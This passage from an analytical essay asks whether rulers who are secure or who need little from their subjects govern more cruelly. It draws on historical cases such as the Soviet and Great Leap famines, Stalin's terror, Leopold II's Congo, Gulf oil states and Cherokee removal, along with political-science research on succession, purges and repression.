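If van der Maat is right, a single ruler with no rivals would have no use for such massacres. A group that took power together might still be dangerous. According to the appendix, winning coalitions can turn on themselves once they have no common enemy, as the Khmer Rouge did in Cambodia after their victory in 1975, and leaders can also invent a group to attack. The Khmer Rouge eventually killed Cambodians for supposedly having Vietnamese minds, an accusation that could be made against anyone.

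### Killing for a vision of society

In his 2004 book *Final Solutions*, Valentino argues that most mass killing outside guerrilla wars comes from leaders' ideas about what society should be like. Communist leaders killed landlords and other supposed class enemies because they wanted a society without such people. Leaders who wanted a country for one ethnic group killed or expelled the others. On this view, a ruler whose plans have no place for a group may kill its members even if they don't threaten him.

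Straus makes a related argument about the stories leaders tell about whom a country belongs to. Rwanda and Ivory Coast both had civil wars along ethnic lines, but only Rwanda had a genocide. Ivory Coast's first president had spent decades describing it as a country of many peoples, while Rwanda's first leaders described theirs as a Hutu nation. Straus thinks the idea of a Hutu nation made it easier for later Rwandan leaders to see all Tutsis as the enemy.

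Statistical evidence also supports a role for ideology. In Harff's study, the odds of genocide were about 2.6 times as high if the ruling elite had an ideology that justified persecuting or eliminating some groups. When Hazlett corrected the timing of the data, the figure rose to about 3.7.

One of van der Maat's two objections is circularity, which also affects ratings of dictators' personalities. People may call a communist leader radical because he killed many people. This criticism is fair, but it applies less to leaders who announced their views in advance, as Hitler did.

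Van der Maat's other objection concerns timing. Mass killing is risky for a ruler because it can provoke resistance or invasion. A ruler who wanted to kill for ideological reasons and also to survive should therefore deal with his rivals first and begin the killing once he felt safe. Van der Maat finds that such killing instead tends to begin when leaders are least secure.

But two of the worst cases predate his data, and both fit the pattern he says is missing. Stalin had defeated his main rivals in the party by the end of 1929, just before he deported huge numbers of better-off peasants and forced the rest onto collective farms. Hitler murdered his most dangerous rivals in the Nazi movement in 1934 and began the mass murder of Jews in 1941. Germany was at war by then, but Jewish civilians were no threat to his rule.

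In the timing argument, Van der Maat assumes that sensible fanatics wait until they are safe. If so, some rulers with murderous plans may never have carried them out because they never felt safe enough. Complete security would remove that obstacle, so ideology is the cause in this section that should worry us most about a ruler who has no enemies and can't be overthrown.

### The Soviet famine of 1932–1933

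Many victims of dictators starved because of policies meant to strengthen the country. In the early 1930s, the Soviet government took over peasants' land and animals and collected grain to feed the cities and pay for imported machinery. Many peasants slaughtered their animals rather than give them up, and harvests fell. Most estimates of deaths in the famine that followed fall between 5.5 and 8.7 million. Several million people died in Ukraine, and about 1.5 million in Kazakhstan, where the government forced herders to settle and took much of their livestock.

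Historians disagree about whether Stalin wanted people to starve. Robert Conquest argued in *The Harvest of Sorrow* (1986) that Stalin used the famine as a weapon against Ukraine. R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft conclude in *The Years of Hunger* (2004) that Stalin's policies caused the famine but that he did not intend it. They note that he reduced the amount of grain Ukraine had to deliver and later sent some food back.

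Stalin also did things that are hard to explain as mistakes. Officials cut off supplies of goods to villages that hadn't delivered enough grain. In January 1933, the government stopped peasants from leaving Ukraine to look for food. The Soviet Union exported more than 1.5 million tons of grain from the 1932 harvest, enough to feed over seven million people for a year at 200 kilograms per person.

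Fear may have played a part even though Stalin had no strong rivals left. In August 1932 he wrote to a colleague that they might lose Ukraine. The following spring, the novelist Mikhail Sholokhov wrote to Stalin about starvation and torture in his home district. Stalin sent grain to the district, but told Sholokhov that its farmers were waging a silent war against the Soviet state. So he knew what was happening, and he thought the starving were partly to blame.

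### The Great Leap famine

In 1958 Mao launched the Great Leap Forward to make China an industrial power within a few years. Officials moved peasants into huge communes and took many of them away from farming to make steel in small furnaces. Most of the steel was useless. Local officials were afraid to report bad harvests, so they reported enormous ones, and the state based its share on those reports and took grain that the peasants needed to eat. Estimates of deaths range from about 15 million to 45 million, and many are near 30 million.

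Few historians think Mao set out to starve the peasants. Frank Dikötter, who gives the highest of these estimates in *Mao's Great Famine* (2010), comes closest to calling the famine mass murder. He estimates that officials and militias tortured or beat at least 2.5 million of the victims to death. He also quotes Mao as saying in March 1959 that it was better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat their fill. His critics reply that Mao was speaking figuratively about cutting the number of industrial projects.

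Van der Maat counts the Great Leap as one of his 12 campaigns and points out that Mao purged Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, in 1959. But the Leap was already a year old, and Mao purged Peng for criticizing it. The policy seems to have made Peng a rival, so it doesn't look like a massacre designed to defeat one.

### Did incompetence kill more people than malice?

If all famine deaths count as mistakes, more people died from incompetence than from malice under both Stalin and Mao. The Soviet famine of 1932 and 1933 and the Great Leap famine together killed an estimated 20 to 54 million people. Executions, camps and deportations under Stalin killed perhaps 3 million, fewer than the Soviet famine did. Harff and van der Maat leave most of the famine deaths out of their figures. Harff lists 65,000 victims in China in 1959, and van der Maat's total of 8 to 11 million is below the lowest estimates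 for the Great Leap alone.

But a policy is no longer just a mistake once the ruler learns of the harm it is causing and continues it. By April 1959, Mao had received a report that about 25 million people in 15 provinces were short of food, and he had already begun to lower some targets. Then, in July, Peng wrote him a private letter criticizing the Leap. Mao dismissed Peng and launched a campaign against people who shared Peng's doubts, and local officials returned to the most extreme policies. China exported about 4 million tons of grain that year.

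By China's official figures, the death rate was 10.8 per thousand in 1957 and 25.4 in 1960. More than half of the extra deaths between 1958 and 1961 came in 1960, after Mao had punished his critics. If the famine killed 15 million people, over 7.5 million of them died that year. Some would have died whatever Mao did, because the harvest had already failed. But China could have saved many of them by stopping grain exports and starting imports then, instead of in 1961.

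A large share of the famine deaths came from something between incompetence and malice. Mao probably didn't want peasants to die, but he cared more about the Great Leap Forward and about being right. A ruler with similar priorities would be just as dangerous if he had no enemies, and better information would help only if he was willing to act on it. The peasants died even though Mao and Stalin needed them to grow food.

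Mao's colleagues eventually limited the damage. From late 1960, as reports of mass death became impossible to ignore, the government retreated from the Great Leap Forward, and Liu Shaoqi and other leaders let peasants farm small plots for themselves again. In 1962 Liu told a large party meeting that in some places the disaster was mostly man-made. Mao removed him during the Cultural Revolution, and Liu died in detention in 1969.

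## Secure tenure, succession and how rulers govern

If fear makes rulers do harm, safer rulers should do less of it. But safety can mean that a ruler expects to stay in power for a long time, that he has an heir whom everyone accepts, or that he can leave office without being imprisoned or killed. These don't always go together. Elizabeth I of England reigned for 44 years and never publicly named an heir. A general who governs for two years and then returns to his barracks has neither a long reign nor an heir, but he may have nothing to fear afterwards.

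Research on kings and dictators suggests that rulers who expect to stay in power protect property better, and that clear succession rules help prevent civil wars. There is much less evidence that security in power makes rulers gentler. One study suggests that secure leaders repress people less often but more severely.

### How dangerous it was to rule

In *Killing Kings*, Eisner (2011) studied 1,513 monarchs in 45 European monarchies between 600 and 1800 and found that 15% were murdered. Another 7% died in battle or in accidents. The murder rate was about 1% a year, which gave a king about an 18% chance of being murdered over twenty years.

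Kings were most often murdered by people who wanted the throne. Enrique of Trastámara, for example, killed his half-brother Pedro I of Castile in 1369 and replaced him. Other kings were killed by neighbouring rulers or by people with a personal grievance. Such murders had become much less common by the end of the eighteenth century.

For modern rulers, much of the danger comes after they lose power. Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza compiled a dataset on leaders in 188 countries from 1875 to 2004, including what happened to each within a year of leaving office. The one-year limit excludes later punishments, such as Augusto Pinochet's arrest by British police in 1998, eight years after he gave up Chile's presidency. Geddes and colleagues found that the danger after losing power is greatest for personalist leaders.

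### Long reigns

In Olson's model, a ruler who expects to stay in power leaves people's property alone because he can tax what it produces. Clague, Keefer and colleagues tested this in *Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies* (1996), using data on how long autocrats had been in power. They found that property and contracts were more secure under autocrats who had ruled for longer. One of their measures of secure property was "contract-intensive money", the share of a country's money that people keep in banks and similar accounts instead of cash. People hold more cash if they think the ruler may seize their deposits or that courts won't make a bank pay.

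This is only a correlation, and the causation could run the other way, since an autocrat who respects property may make fewer enemies and last longer. Time already served is also a poor guide to how long a ruler expects to last, because a dictator in his fortieth year in power probably won't rule for much longer.

Papaioannou and van Zanden (2012), in *The Dictator Effect*, found nearly the opposite in Africa and the Near East, where long years in office harmed economic growth. One explanation they considered was that a dictator's time horizon shrinks, turning him from a stationary bandit back into a roving one. The published version, *The dictator effect* (2014), instead attributes the harm to poor information and the "winner effect", the idea that repeated victories change a person's personality. Slower growth late in a reign is consistent with both explanations.

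Both findings could be true if a ruler's prospects first improve and then decline. In the earlier example, a canal costs the ruler 10 and brings him 2 a year, starting next year, for as long as he rules.

| Stage of the reign | Chance of surviving each year in power | What he expects to earn | Does he dig the canal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 75% | 6 | No |
| Established | 92% | 23 | Yes |
| Old or ailing | 80% | 8 | No |

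Researchers who mostly compare new dictators with established ones would find that time in office helps, but they could find that it hurts if their data include many dictators in their third or fourth decade in power. The two studies also measure different things, and a dictator who leaves bank deposits alone can still waste a fortune on a steelworks that nobody dares to criticize.

Even a ruler who expects to stay in power may not want property to be secure. *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?* (Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple, 2025) cites the economist James Robinson's objection that the rule of law tends to conflict with a dictator's hold on power. A merchant whose wealth the ruler can't seize can use it to fund an opposition.

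*Ruling elites' rotation and asset ownership* (2015) makes a different argument against Olson, that turnover within the ruling elite can itself make property safer. A minister who owns factories and expects to lose office will want laws that protect him from the next minister, a reason that a ruler who never expected to leave would not have.

Patience also differs from concern for other people. Millemaci and colleagues tried to measure both by combining data on health, education, other public goods and careful decision-making into a score for "long-term benevolence". In their data on more than 100 countries from 1960 to 2019, democracies scored at least 0.85 standard deviations higher than autocracies in every decade.

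They also looked for a group of unusually benevolent autocracies that might explain why growth varies so much between dictators, but didn't find one. For any given score, the share of democracies above it is at least as large as the share of autocracies. Singapore and Bhutan score well, but the researchers conclude that self-interest probably explains most rapid growth under autocrats.

The score infers governments' motives from outcomes, so a kind but incompetent ruler would look selfish. If the conclusion is right, though, many autocrats who made their countries rich had little reason to do so except that they needed the growth.

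### Rulers with little future left

*No Country for Old Men* (Jong-A-Pin and Mierau, 2022) tests whether economic growth suffers as dictators age. In its model, growth slows when a dictator's time horizon gets shorter, whether because he is more likely to die or to lose power. Data on dictators from 116 countries support this. The analysis controls for lasting differences between dictators, so the result doesn't arise just because worse dictators happened to be older.

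But a dictator who is a year older has also spent another year surrounded by people who agree with him. Jong-A-Pin and Mierau report that their result holds when they allow for time in office. Even so, age and tenure increase together within a single reign, so their effects are hard to separate. Failing health could also make a ruler less competent. The cause matters if medicine could greatly extend a ruler's life, because a longer future might improve his policies, while more years of isolation might make them worse.

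It is less clear whether old dictators become crueller. Mao was 72 when he launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966. He had seen Khrushchev denounce Stalin and worried that his own successors would abandon his policies after he died, which was probably one of his motives. A model in which a ruler cares only about revenue during his lifetime would leave out this motive. An old ruler who cares about his legacy may have a very long time horizon, and this may lead him to harm other people.

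### Settled heirs

A king who cares about his son has a reason to leave him a prosperous country, but an heir can also be dangerous. Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) explain in *Delivering Stability* that if a king has no successor, powerful nobles have little reason to stay loyal, because he can't reward them after his death. But if he chooses one, that person has the means and a motive to overthrow him. Elizabeth I knew this problem from experience, because plotters had wanted to put her on the throne while her sister Mary was queen.

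Primogeniture, the rule that the eldest son inherits, can reduce the risk that an heir will try to seize the throne early. A son is usually young enough to wait for his father to die, whereas a king's brother might die before the king does.

Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* summarizes later research on 27 European monarchies between 1000 and 1800. Primogeniture was associated with fewer coups, longer reigns and fewer civil wars over the succession. Electing kings or letting brothers inherit had the advantage of more often producing an adult who could lead an army. The comparison doesn't prove that primogeniture protected kings, because it may have been easier to adopt in kingdoms that were already stable.

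There is better evidence that successions themselves caused wars. OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022) describes a monarch's death as a moment of insecurity that ended only when a new monarch had established himself. Civil wars also killed kings, so a simple count of wars around royal deaths would be misleading. Kokkonen and Sundell therefore used natural deaths, as Jones and Olken did when they studied growth. *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe* (2020) reports their finding that successions substantially increased the risk of civil war across 28 states over 800 years.

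That is a credible natural experiment on the effect of losing a king. They also found that wars of succession fell sharply when hereditary monarchies replaced elective ones, but this is weaker evidence because kingdoms didn't choose their succession rules at random.

Peaceful successions are good for subjects whatever the new king is like, but that doesn't show whether having an heir makes a king govern better. *Property rights in dictatorships* finds that monarchies protect property relatively well, even compared with democracies. It attributes this to dynastic succession and to insiders' confidence that they will keep their positions under the next king.

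In *The Logic of Hereditary Rule*, Besley and Reynal-Querol (2017) used family history to identify hereditary leaders between 1874 and 2004. Economic growth was faster under hereditary leaders, but only where executive power had few limits. They compare hereditary rule to an informal contract that gives rulers better incentives. If people leave a family in power only while it governs well, a bad ruler risks his children's inheritance as well as his own job. A family that nobody could remove would not face that risk.

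This evidence is also correlational. Only 6.4% of the leaders were hereditary under the main definition, and some families may have kept power because their countries were already doing well.

Roman history offers a counterexample. From 96 to 161, four emperors in a row had no surviving son and adopted capable adults as their successors. The next emperor, Marcus Aurelius, left the empire to his son Commodus, who ruled so badly that people close to him had him strangled.

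### Safety after leaving office

In 1979 Idi Amin fled Uganda as rebels and Tanzanian troops approached the capital, and he later lived comfortably in Saudi Arabia. In 2011 Muammar Gaddafi turned down offers of refuge and fought until rebels killed him. Krcmaric uses the two cases to ask whether the threat of international punishment makes leaders less willing to flee. The International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for Gaddafi's arrest that June, so exile may have seemed less safe to him than it had to Amin. If that is why he stayed, the threat of punishment made it harder to persuade him to leave, even if it deterred others from committing crimes.

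The same reasoning applies to foreign wars. Debs and Goemans, in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, argue that leaders make more concessions for peace when losing office would hurt them less. A leader who expects his successor to execute him may prefer to keep fighting rather than risk an unpopular treaty. Their model correctly predicted which types of autocracy were more often involved in wars, but leaders weren't assigned safe or dangerous retirements at random, so other differences between them could explain the pattern.

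In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) model how rulers can make their own retirement more dangerous. Repression makes a challenge less likely, but it gives anyone who does overthrow the ruler a stronger reason to kill him, because someone with a record of repression would be dangerous if he returned to power. The ruler therefore comes to care more about his subordinates' loyalty than their ability.

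A capable adviser is a risk to a ruler because he can tell when to change sides. Suppose the ruler has an even chance of being vulnerable. An adviser whose information is right 95% of the time can be 95% sure that the ruler is vulnerable, and may then betray him. An adviser whose information is right 60% of the time can never be more than 60% sure, so he is more likely to stay loyal. But he also gives worse advice, so the ruler makes worse decisions.

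This is a theory, but Egorov and Sonin do give an example. Francisco Franco appointed competent reformers in the late 1950s, after repression in Spain had fallen sharply. One example can't show which change caused the other.

### Purges by dictators who seem safe

*Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (Sudduth, 2016) found that dictators tend to purge their generals when a coup is less likely to succeed, rather than when they most fear one. Dismissing a powerful officer can provoke a coup. In 1999, Pakistan's prime minister Nawaz Sharif dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad, and the army took over the government within 17 hours.

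In Sudduth's model, officers compare their chances of overthrowing the dictator now and later. Suppose they have a 10% chance this year but would normally have a 40% chance next year. The dictator can dismiss enough of them to reduce next year's chance to just above 10%, and the remaining officers will still do better to wait. If they have a 40% chance this year too, any purge would reduce next year's chance below that, so they would do better to attempt a coup immediately.

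Her data cover 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003. These leaders carried out military purges in 320 of 3,200 years of rule, or 10%. Dictators who had seized power in a coup were unusually safe from another coup for about three years, probably because they had just shown how many officers supported them. They were also more likely to purge officers in their first years than later. Dictators who came to power in other ways were at greatest risk of a coup when they started, which was also when they were least likely to purge officers.

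This evidence is correlational too. Nobody can observe the risk of a coup directly, so Sudduth estimated it from factors such as economic growth, military spending and time in office, which could also affect purges in other ways.

Even if she is right, her finding doesn't show that safety makes dictators vicious. Her definition of a purge includes dismissing or demoting an officer, so a purge need not be violent. The dictators were also safe only for the moment, and in her theory they purge officers because they fear a future coup. A ruler who was sure nobody could ever remove him would not have that reason.

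Sudduth's results do not necessarily contradict van der Maat's finding that mass killing is more likely after signs of rivalry at the top. He counts coups as signs of rivalry, while she treats a successful coup as the start of a safe period for the new ruler, so a massacre soon after a successful coup could support either theory.

China provides a recent example of a purge without an obvious threat. *Double-Edged Swords* (Sudduth, 2026) reports that Xi Jinping has removed five of the six generals on the country's top military body since 2022, including Zhang Youxia, who had been regarded as a close ally. Xi's motives for removing Zhang are unclear. Sudduth thinks that purging generals without any backlash makes other officers even less willing to resist. She reports that military purges in the previous three years make elites nearly 13% less likely to succeed in removing a leader.

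### Stalin's terror

Stalin had no strong rivals left by the early 1930s, and *Personalization and Elite Rhetoric* (2025) treats officials' praise for him in speeches from then on as a sign of how much power he had. Yet his government shot about 680,000 people in 1937 and 1938, according to police records. The victims of the terror included most of the party's 1934 Central Committee and three of the army's five marshals.

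Political Violence at a Glance's *The Logic of Autocratic Purges* describes research finding that dictators are more likely to imprison dangerous members of the elite than to execute them, because imprisonment is safer for the dictator. Stalin could execute so many because he controlled the secret police and his victims' friends could do little to him. This fits Sudduth's view that a dictator who can organize a large, violent purge has usually already consolidated his power.

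Most of the victims, however, were outside the elite, and few of them could have threatened Stalin's position. In July 1937 an order gave each region quotas for executing or imprisoning formerly better-off peasants, criminals and other supposed enemies. Separate campaigns targeted Poles, Germans and other minorities.

Historians disagree about Stalin's motives for the Great Terror. Robert Conquest emphasized Stalin's desire for complete personal power. Oleg Khlevniuk thinks Stalin expected a war and wanted to destroy anyone who might help the enemy, and J. Arch Getty describes a leadership afraid of its own officials and subjects. If Khlevniuk or Getty is right, Stalin was frightened even though he had no serious rival, so removing a ruler's rivals may not be enough to make him feel safe.

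The terror also stopped when Stalin wanted it to, and his subjects had no way to make him stop sooner. He ended the mass operations in November 1938 and later had the police chief who had run them shot.

### Repression by secure leaders

Stalin was an extreme case, but there is also statistical evidence on ordinary repression. *Policy Disputes, Political Survival, and the Onset and Severity of State Repression* (Ritter 2014) uses data on all states from 1990 to 2004. It finds that as leaders became more secure in office, repression became less likely, but it was more severe when it occurred.

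Fewer incidents do not necessarily mean fewer victims. Suppose an insecure leader represses people in 30 years out of 100, with 20 victims in each of those years, while a secure leader does so in 10 years out of 100, with 80 victims in each. The secure leader would have 800 victims, compared with 600 for the insecure one.

One reason may be that people seldom challenge a leader they have little chance of removing. In her dissertation, *Conflict Processes and Courts* (2010), Ritter argues that groups who do challenge a strong leader use severe tactics, even though they expect a severe response. She measured political security with a yearly rating of each government's stability. This measure is imperfect, because a government may look stable partly as a result of crushing its last opponents. The ratings also cover democracies, so the result may not hold among dictators alone.

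Frantz and colleagues find that repression increases as power becomes more personal, which is the closest thing to a comparison of dictators before and after they consolidate power. If consolidation made dictators feel safe and safety made them gentle, one would expect repression to fall. But consolidation also weakens restraints on a dictator, and he may keep repressing people because he thinks his rivals will return if he stops.

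To separate these explanations, researchers would need to study events that made dictators safer without giving them more control over their own side. The natural death of an exiled rival might be one. If repression usually eased after such deaths, that would be much better evidence that security makes rulers gentler.

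## Rulers who did not need the people they ruled

Even Stalin needed peasants and factory workers, but a few rulers have needed much less from the people they ruled. Leopold II of Belgium needed only labour from the people of the Congo. Some oil states can fund themselves without taxing anyone, and the United States wanted Native Americans' land but seldom their labour. All of these governments still needed some people, but the people they harmed could do very little to stop them.

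### Leopold's two countries

Leopold II was king of Belgium from 1865 to 1909. From 1885 to 1908 he also personally owned the Congo Free State, which was more than seventy times the size of Belgium and which he never visited. *Leopold II and the Selectorate* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) treats this as a natural experiment, because the same man ruled two countries at once under very different limits. In the Congo he could make any law he liked, while in Belgium his ministers needed the support of an elected parliament. There he backed public works for the unemployed in 1886 and an 1889 law that stopped children under twelve from working.

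At first the Congo cost Leopold more than it earned. In 1891 and 1892 he claimed most of its land and everything that grew there, just as the new pneumatic tyre was raising demand for rubber. His government then made Africans collect wild rubber as a tax. It leased two large areas to Abir and Anversoise, companies in which he held a majority stake.

*Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule*, by Lowes and Montero, describes how these companies worked. One or two European agents ran each post, counted the men in nearby villages and demanded about 4 kilograms of dried rubber from each man every two weeks. In one area, collecting this much took ten days out of every fourteen. The companies put armed sentries in the villages, usually outsiders, who would be more willing to hurt the villagers. If a man fell short, they might whip him, hold his family hostage or kill him. In July 1902, agents at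 one post were holding 44 village chiefs in prison. Soldiers had to produce a human hand for every bullet they used, to prove they had not wasted it.

Olson's model suggests that a ruler who expects to keep a territory will protect the people who work for him. Leopold reportedly called cutting off hands idiotic because hands were the one thing he needed in the Congo. But his agents had financial incentives to deliver more rubber and stayed for only a few years, so they behaved more like Olson's roving bandits. They left people too little time to grow food, and by 1905 the rubber in the upper Congo was nearly gone.

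Roes (2010), in *Towards a History of Mass Violence in the Etat Indépendant du Congo*, warns against attributing all of this to Leopold's character. Slave raiders and warlords were already fighting over much of the region. The new state had little money and few officials, and local agents and their African auxiliaries improvised much of the violence. Mutinies and armed resistance kept sizeable areas out of the state's control. These conditions help explain why the system was so chaotic, but Leopold kept demanding more revenue even though he had the authority to demand less.

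### Deaths in the Congo and the end of Leopold's rule

Nobody counted the Congo's population in 1885, so the size of its later decline is unknown. Published estimates range from about 3 million people to more than 20 million. The best-known figure is 10 million deaths, about half the population, but it covers 1880 to 1920, a period that begins before Leopold's rule and ends twelve years after it.

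Sleeping sickness and smallpox killed many of these people, and the birth rate fell. Some historians therefore think state violence contributed little to the decline. Roes replies that forced labour and the burning of crops left people too hungry and exhausted to resist disease, and that the epidemics spread along the state's own transport routes. The population also fell sharply in some places the major epidemics did not reach. Violence probably killed fewer people directly than disease did, but Leopold's government bears some responsibility for many of the other deaths.

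Lowes and Montero found that more than a century later, people just inside the rubber companies' old borders have less education, less wealth and worse health than people just outside. The borders followed river basins that Europeans had barely explored, so villages on either side had been much alike before the companies came. The comparison measures only the extra harm from the companies, because Leopold ruled the villages outside as well.

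Foreigners did the most to end Leopold's rule. The British campaigner E. D. Morel noticed that ships brought great wealth out of the Congo and carried back little except weapons. He and many missionaries publicized the abuses. Leopold was forced to appoint a commission, which confirmed the abuses in 1905. Belgium took over the colony in 1908.

Even so, forced rubber collection continued. *After Red Rubber*, by Van Oost and Henriet, describes an official in the Aruwimi district who led an attack on several villages in April 1910 and reportedly massacred 167 men, women and children. The government finished phasing out the district's rubber tax in 1912, when hardly any wild rubber was left to collect.

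### What one man in two roles can and can't show

Leopold had the same character in Belgium and the Congo, so neither his personality nor a change in it can explain why he treated Belgians so much better. Fear of being overthrown explains little either, since the Congolese could not threaten his throne. The contrast best fits release, meaning that Leopold was willing to have people flogged and killed for money and did so where he could get away with it.

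But a different owner might have behaved differently. Bueno de Mesquita writes that Leopold exploited people almost without limit, as selectorate theory expects any unconstrained ruler to do. One man's behaviour can't establish how all such rulers behave, and in the same article Bueno de Mesquita names Lee Kuan Yew and Deng Xiaoping as autocrats who cared about the public.

The two countries differed in more than the limits on Leopold's power. He could meet Belgian workers, and he probably felt more sympathy for them than for Africans he had never seen. Belgium had no wild rubber to seize. Leopold was also only partly responsible for Belgium's good record, because parliament passed the labour laws after riots and strikes in 1886 frightened the government.

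Bueno de Mesquita tests whether racism explains Leopold's treatment of the Congolese by comparing him with Mobutu, who was Congolese himself and also looted the country and had opponents killed. The comparison shows that a ruler can treat the Congolese badly without being a white racist, but it doesn't rule out that racism affected how Leopold ruled. Bueno de Mesquita holds Mobutu responsible for hundreds of thousands of deaths and Leopold for millions, and racism, distance or the rubber boom could explain part of that difference.

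The French Congo makes it harder to blame Leopold's absolute power for the abuses in his colony. France was a republic with an elected parliament, but it leased land to similar companies, and Van Oost and Henriet report similar abuses in the French Congo. Belgium's parliament didn't stop the killings in Aruwimi either. Constraints on the French and Belgian governments mostly protected their own voters.

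### Oil money and the people who live near it

A few foreign companies can pump oil with a small staff, so a ruler who lives on oil revenue needs little work from his subjects. Teodoro Obiang took power in Equatorial Guinea in 1979 by overthrowing his uncle Macías. In the 1990s, companies found large oil fields off the coast. By 2008 the country's average income was close to that of some European countries, but most of its people were still poor, and roughly one child in ten died before the age of five. In 2017 a French court convicted Obiang's son, the vice-president, of spending stolen public money on a mansion and cars in Paris.

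The monarchies of the Persian Gulf also depend largely on oil and gas revenue, but they share much more of it with their citizens. Qatar, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates give citizens free schooling and health care, well-paid government jobs and help with housing. In Qatar, citizens are about a tenth of the population. Most of the rest are migrant workers, whose visas traditionally depended on a single employer. Many employers have kept workers' passports or failed to pay their wages. Qatar loosened the rules tying workers to employers before it hosted the 2022 football World Cup, while foreign journalists and trade unions were watching.

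| Group | What the ruler needs from them | What restrains the ruler | How they fare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equatorial Guineans | Little, apart from loyal relatives and guards | Fear of a coup, and some pressure from foreign courts | Mostly poor, with little freedom |
| Gulf citizens | Loyalty, and some work in government and the security forces | The ruling family, fear of unrest and family ties | Well off, with little political freedom |
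| Migrant workers in the Gulf | Most of the work in private companies | Foreign criticism and the need to keep recruiting | Often earn more than at home, but have few rights |

Gulf rulers rely more on migrants' labour than on citizens', yet they treat citizens much better. Migrants are essential as a group, but each one is easy to replace. If a construction worker in Dubai goes on strike, the government can deport him and his employer can hire someone else from Nepal or Bangladesh. So a ruler's need for workers doesn't protect them unless they can withhold their labour.

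Oil also seems to make autocrats safer. Joseph Wright, Erica Frantz and Barbara Geddes found in 2015 that autocratic regimes with rising oil income were less likely to lose power to a rival autocratic group, perhaps because they spent more on their armies. Matthew Fails reported in 2020 that oil income tends to increase a dictator's personal power. The Gulf monarchies are partial exceptions because many of their rulers still have to consult powerful relatives.

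The evidence on violence is mixed. Hoeffler reviews a study by Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, who found that mass killing was more likely in countries with more oil income. But they counted killings by rebels as well as governments, and another study found no clear link between natural resource income and genocide. Esteban and his colleagues also found that ethnic groups were more likely to be attacked if their own region produced oil or diamonds. That looks more like attackers wanting the oil or diamonds than a ruler having no use for the people.

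### Native Americans and their land

In the eighteenth century, governments in North America often needed Native Americans. Traders bought furs from Native hunters, and Britain, France and later the United States competed for Native allies. A Native nation could get better terms from one power by threatening to side with another. Nations east of the Mississippi lost most of this leverage after the War of 1812, when Britain stopped supporting them. Cotton planters wanted their land and already had enslaved people to work it, so they did not need Native labor.

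In 1830 Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, which let the president move eastern Native nations across the Mississippi. The vote in the House of Representatives was 102 to 97. The Cherokee had a written constitution, a newspaper and good lawyers. They won a Supreme Court case against the state of Georgia in 1832, but Georgia ignored the ruling and President Andrew Jackson did not enforce it. In 1838 soldiers rounded up most of the roughly 16,000 Cherokees who remained and sent them west. The usual estimate is that about 4,000 died.

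Jackson was a constrained ruler who faced a court, a legislature, a hostile press and regular elections. But limits on a ruler do little for people who cannot help enforce them. Very few Cherokees could vote, and many of the people who could vote wanted Cherokee land.

The Native population of what is now the continental United States fell from perhaps 600,000 in 1800 to about 240,000 in 1900. Disease killed the most people, and war, hunger and expulsion made it deadlier. The historian Benjamin Madley estimates that settlers, militias and soldiers killed between about 9,500 and 16,000 Native people in California from 1846 to 1873. Some Californians forced Native people to work for them, but this demand for labour did not prevent the massacres.

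Elsewhere, the government moved people more often than it killed them, partly because wars were expensive. Officials argued that feeding Native Americans was cheaper than fighting them, but the food that reached the reservations was often bad or insufficient. This neglect is roughly what one would expect from a government that only wanted people to stay out of the way.

### Armed groups with money from outside

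A rebel army without money needs villagers to supply food, recruits and information. An army that controls a diamond mine, or has a foreign government paying for its weapons, needs less of their help. Hoeffler describes the political scientist Jeremy Weinstein's argument that rebel groups with such funding abuse civilians more because they rely less on civilian help.

Weinstein compared several rebel movements in his 2007 book *Inside Rebellion*. Uganda's National Resistance Army had little outside money, relied on villagers and mostly kept its fighters under control. Renamo, in Mozambique, lived on support from Rhodesia and then South Africa, and became notorious for killing and mutilating civilians. Weinstein thinks that money also affects who joins, with poor movements attracting people who believe in the cause and rich ones attracting people who want to loot. If he is right, some of the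 extra violence in rich movements comes from the kind of people who join them rather than from the movements' not needing civilians.

Hoeffler also reviews statistical work by Reed Wood, who found that rebel groups with popular support killed fewer civilians as they grew stronger, while groups with foreign sponsors killed more. Wood did not find the same effect for money from gems or drugs, although Weinstein's argument predicts it. Perhaps rebels who sell diamonds or cocaine still need local people to mine the diamonds or grow the coca.

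A sponsor can also restrain the group it pays. In another study that Hoeffler describes, Salehyan, Siroky and Wood found less violence against civilians when the sponsor was a democracy, and more when a group had several sponsors, none of which could control it alone. Some of these patterns may arise because brutal groups lose the support of villagers and must look for money abroad. Rebels are also fighting for their lives, so their behavior is a poor guide to what they would do if they had already won.

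### Was it greed rather than power?

Leopold wanted rubber, the Obiang family wanted oil money, and American settlers wanted land. One could conclude that greed caused the harm, and that a ruler who already had everything he wanted would have left these people alone.

Greed was clearly Leopold's main motive in the Congo, but he wanted money in Belgium too, where he could not take people hostage to get it. His greed did so much more damage in the Congo because the people there could not stop him. Most people want more money than they have, so differences in power may explain more of the variation in rulers' behavior than differences in greed do.

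Wealth also may not satisfy a greedy ruler, since one who wants monuments or an empire can always use more money. Leopold was already a rich king when he acquired the Congo. Roes thinks Leopold's aims were largely political, and notes that he spent heavily on expeditions to the Nile and on grand buildings.

Rulers in these cases also acted from motives other than greed. From the late nineteenth century, the United States government sent many Native children to boarding schools that punished them for speaking their own languages. The schools cost money and were not a way to acquire land. Many of the officials and teachers believed they were improving the children. Parents who objected had little power to keep their children at home.

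### Generosity when it costs little

How Gulf rulers treat their citizens is the most hopeful of these cases, because the rulers could keep much more of the money for themselves. But generosity costs them unusually little, because they have so few citizens. Suppose a ruler receives $60 billion a year from gas and gives away a tenth of it. In a country with 300,000 citizens, each would get $20,000. If he shared it among all 3 million residents, including migrants, each would get $2,000. In a country of 230 million people, each would get about $26.

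But a ruler who can afford to be generous may still choose not to be. During Equatorial Guinea's oil boom, government revenue was several thousand dollars per person each year. Obiang could have made his people much better off and still been extremely rich.

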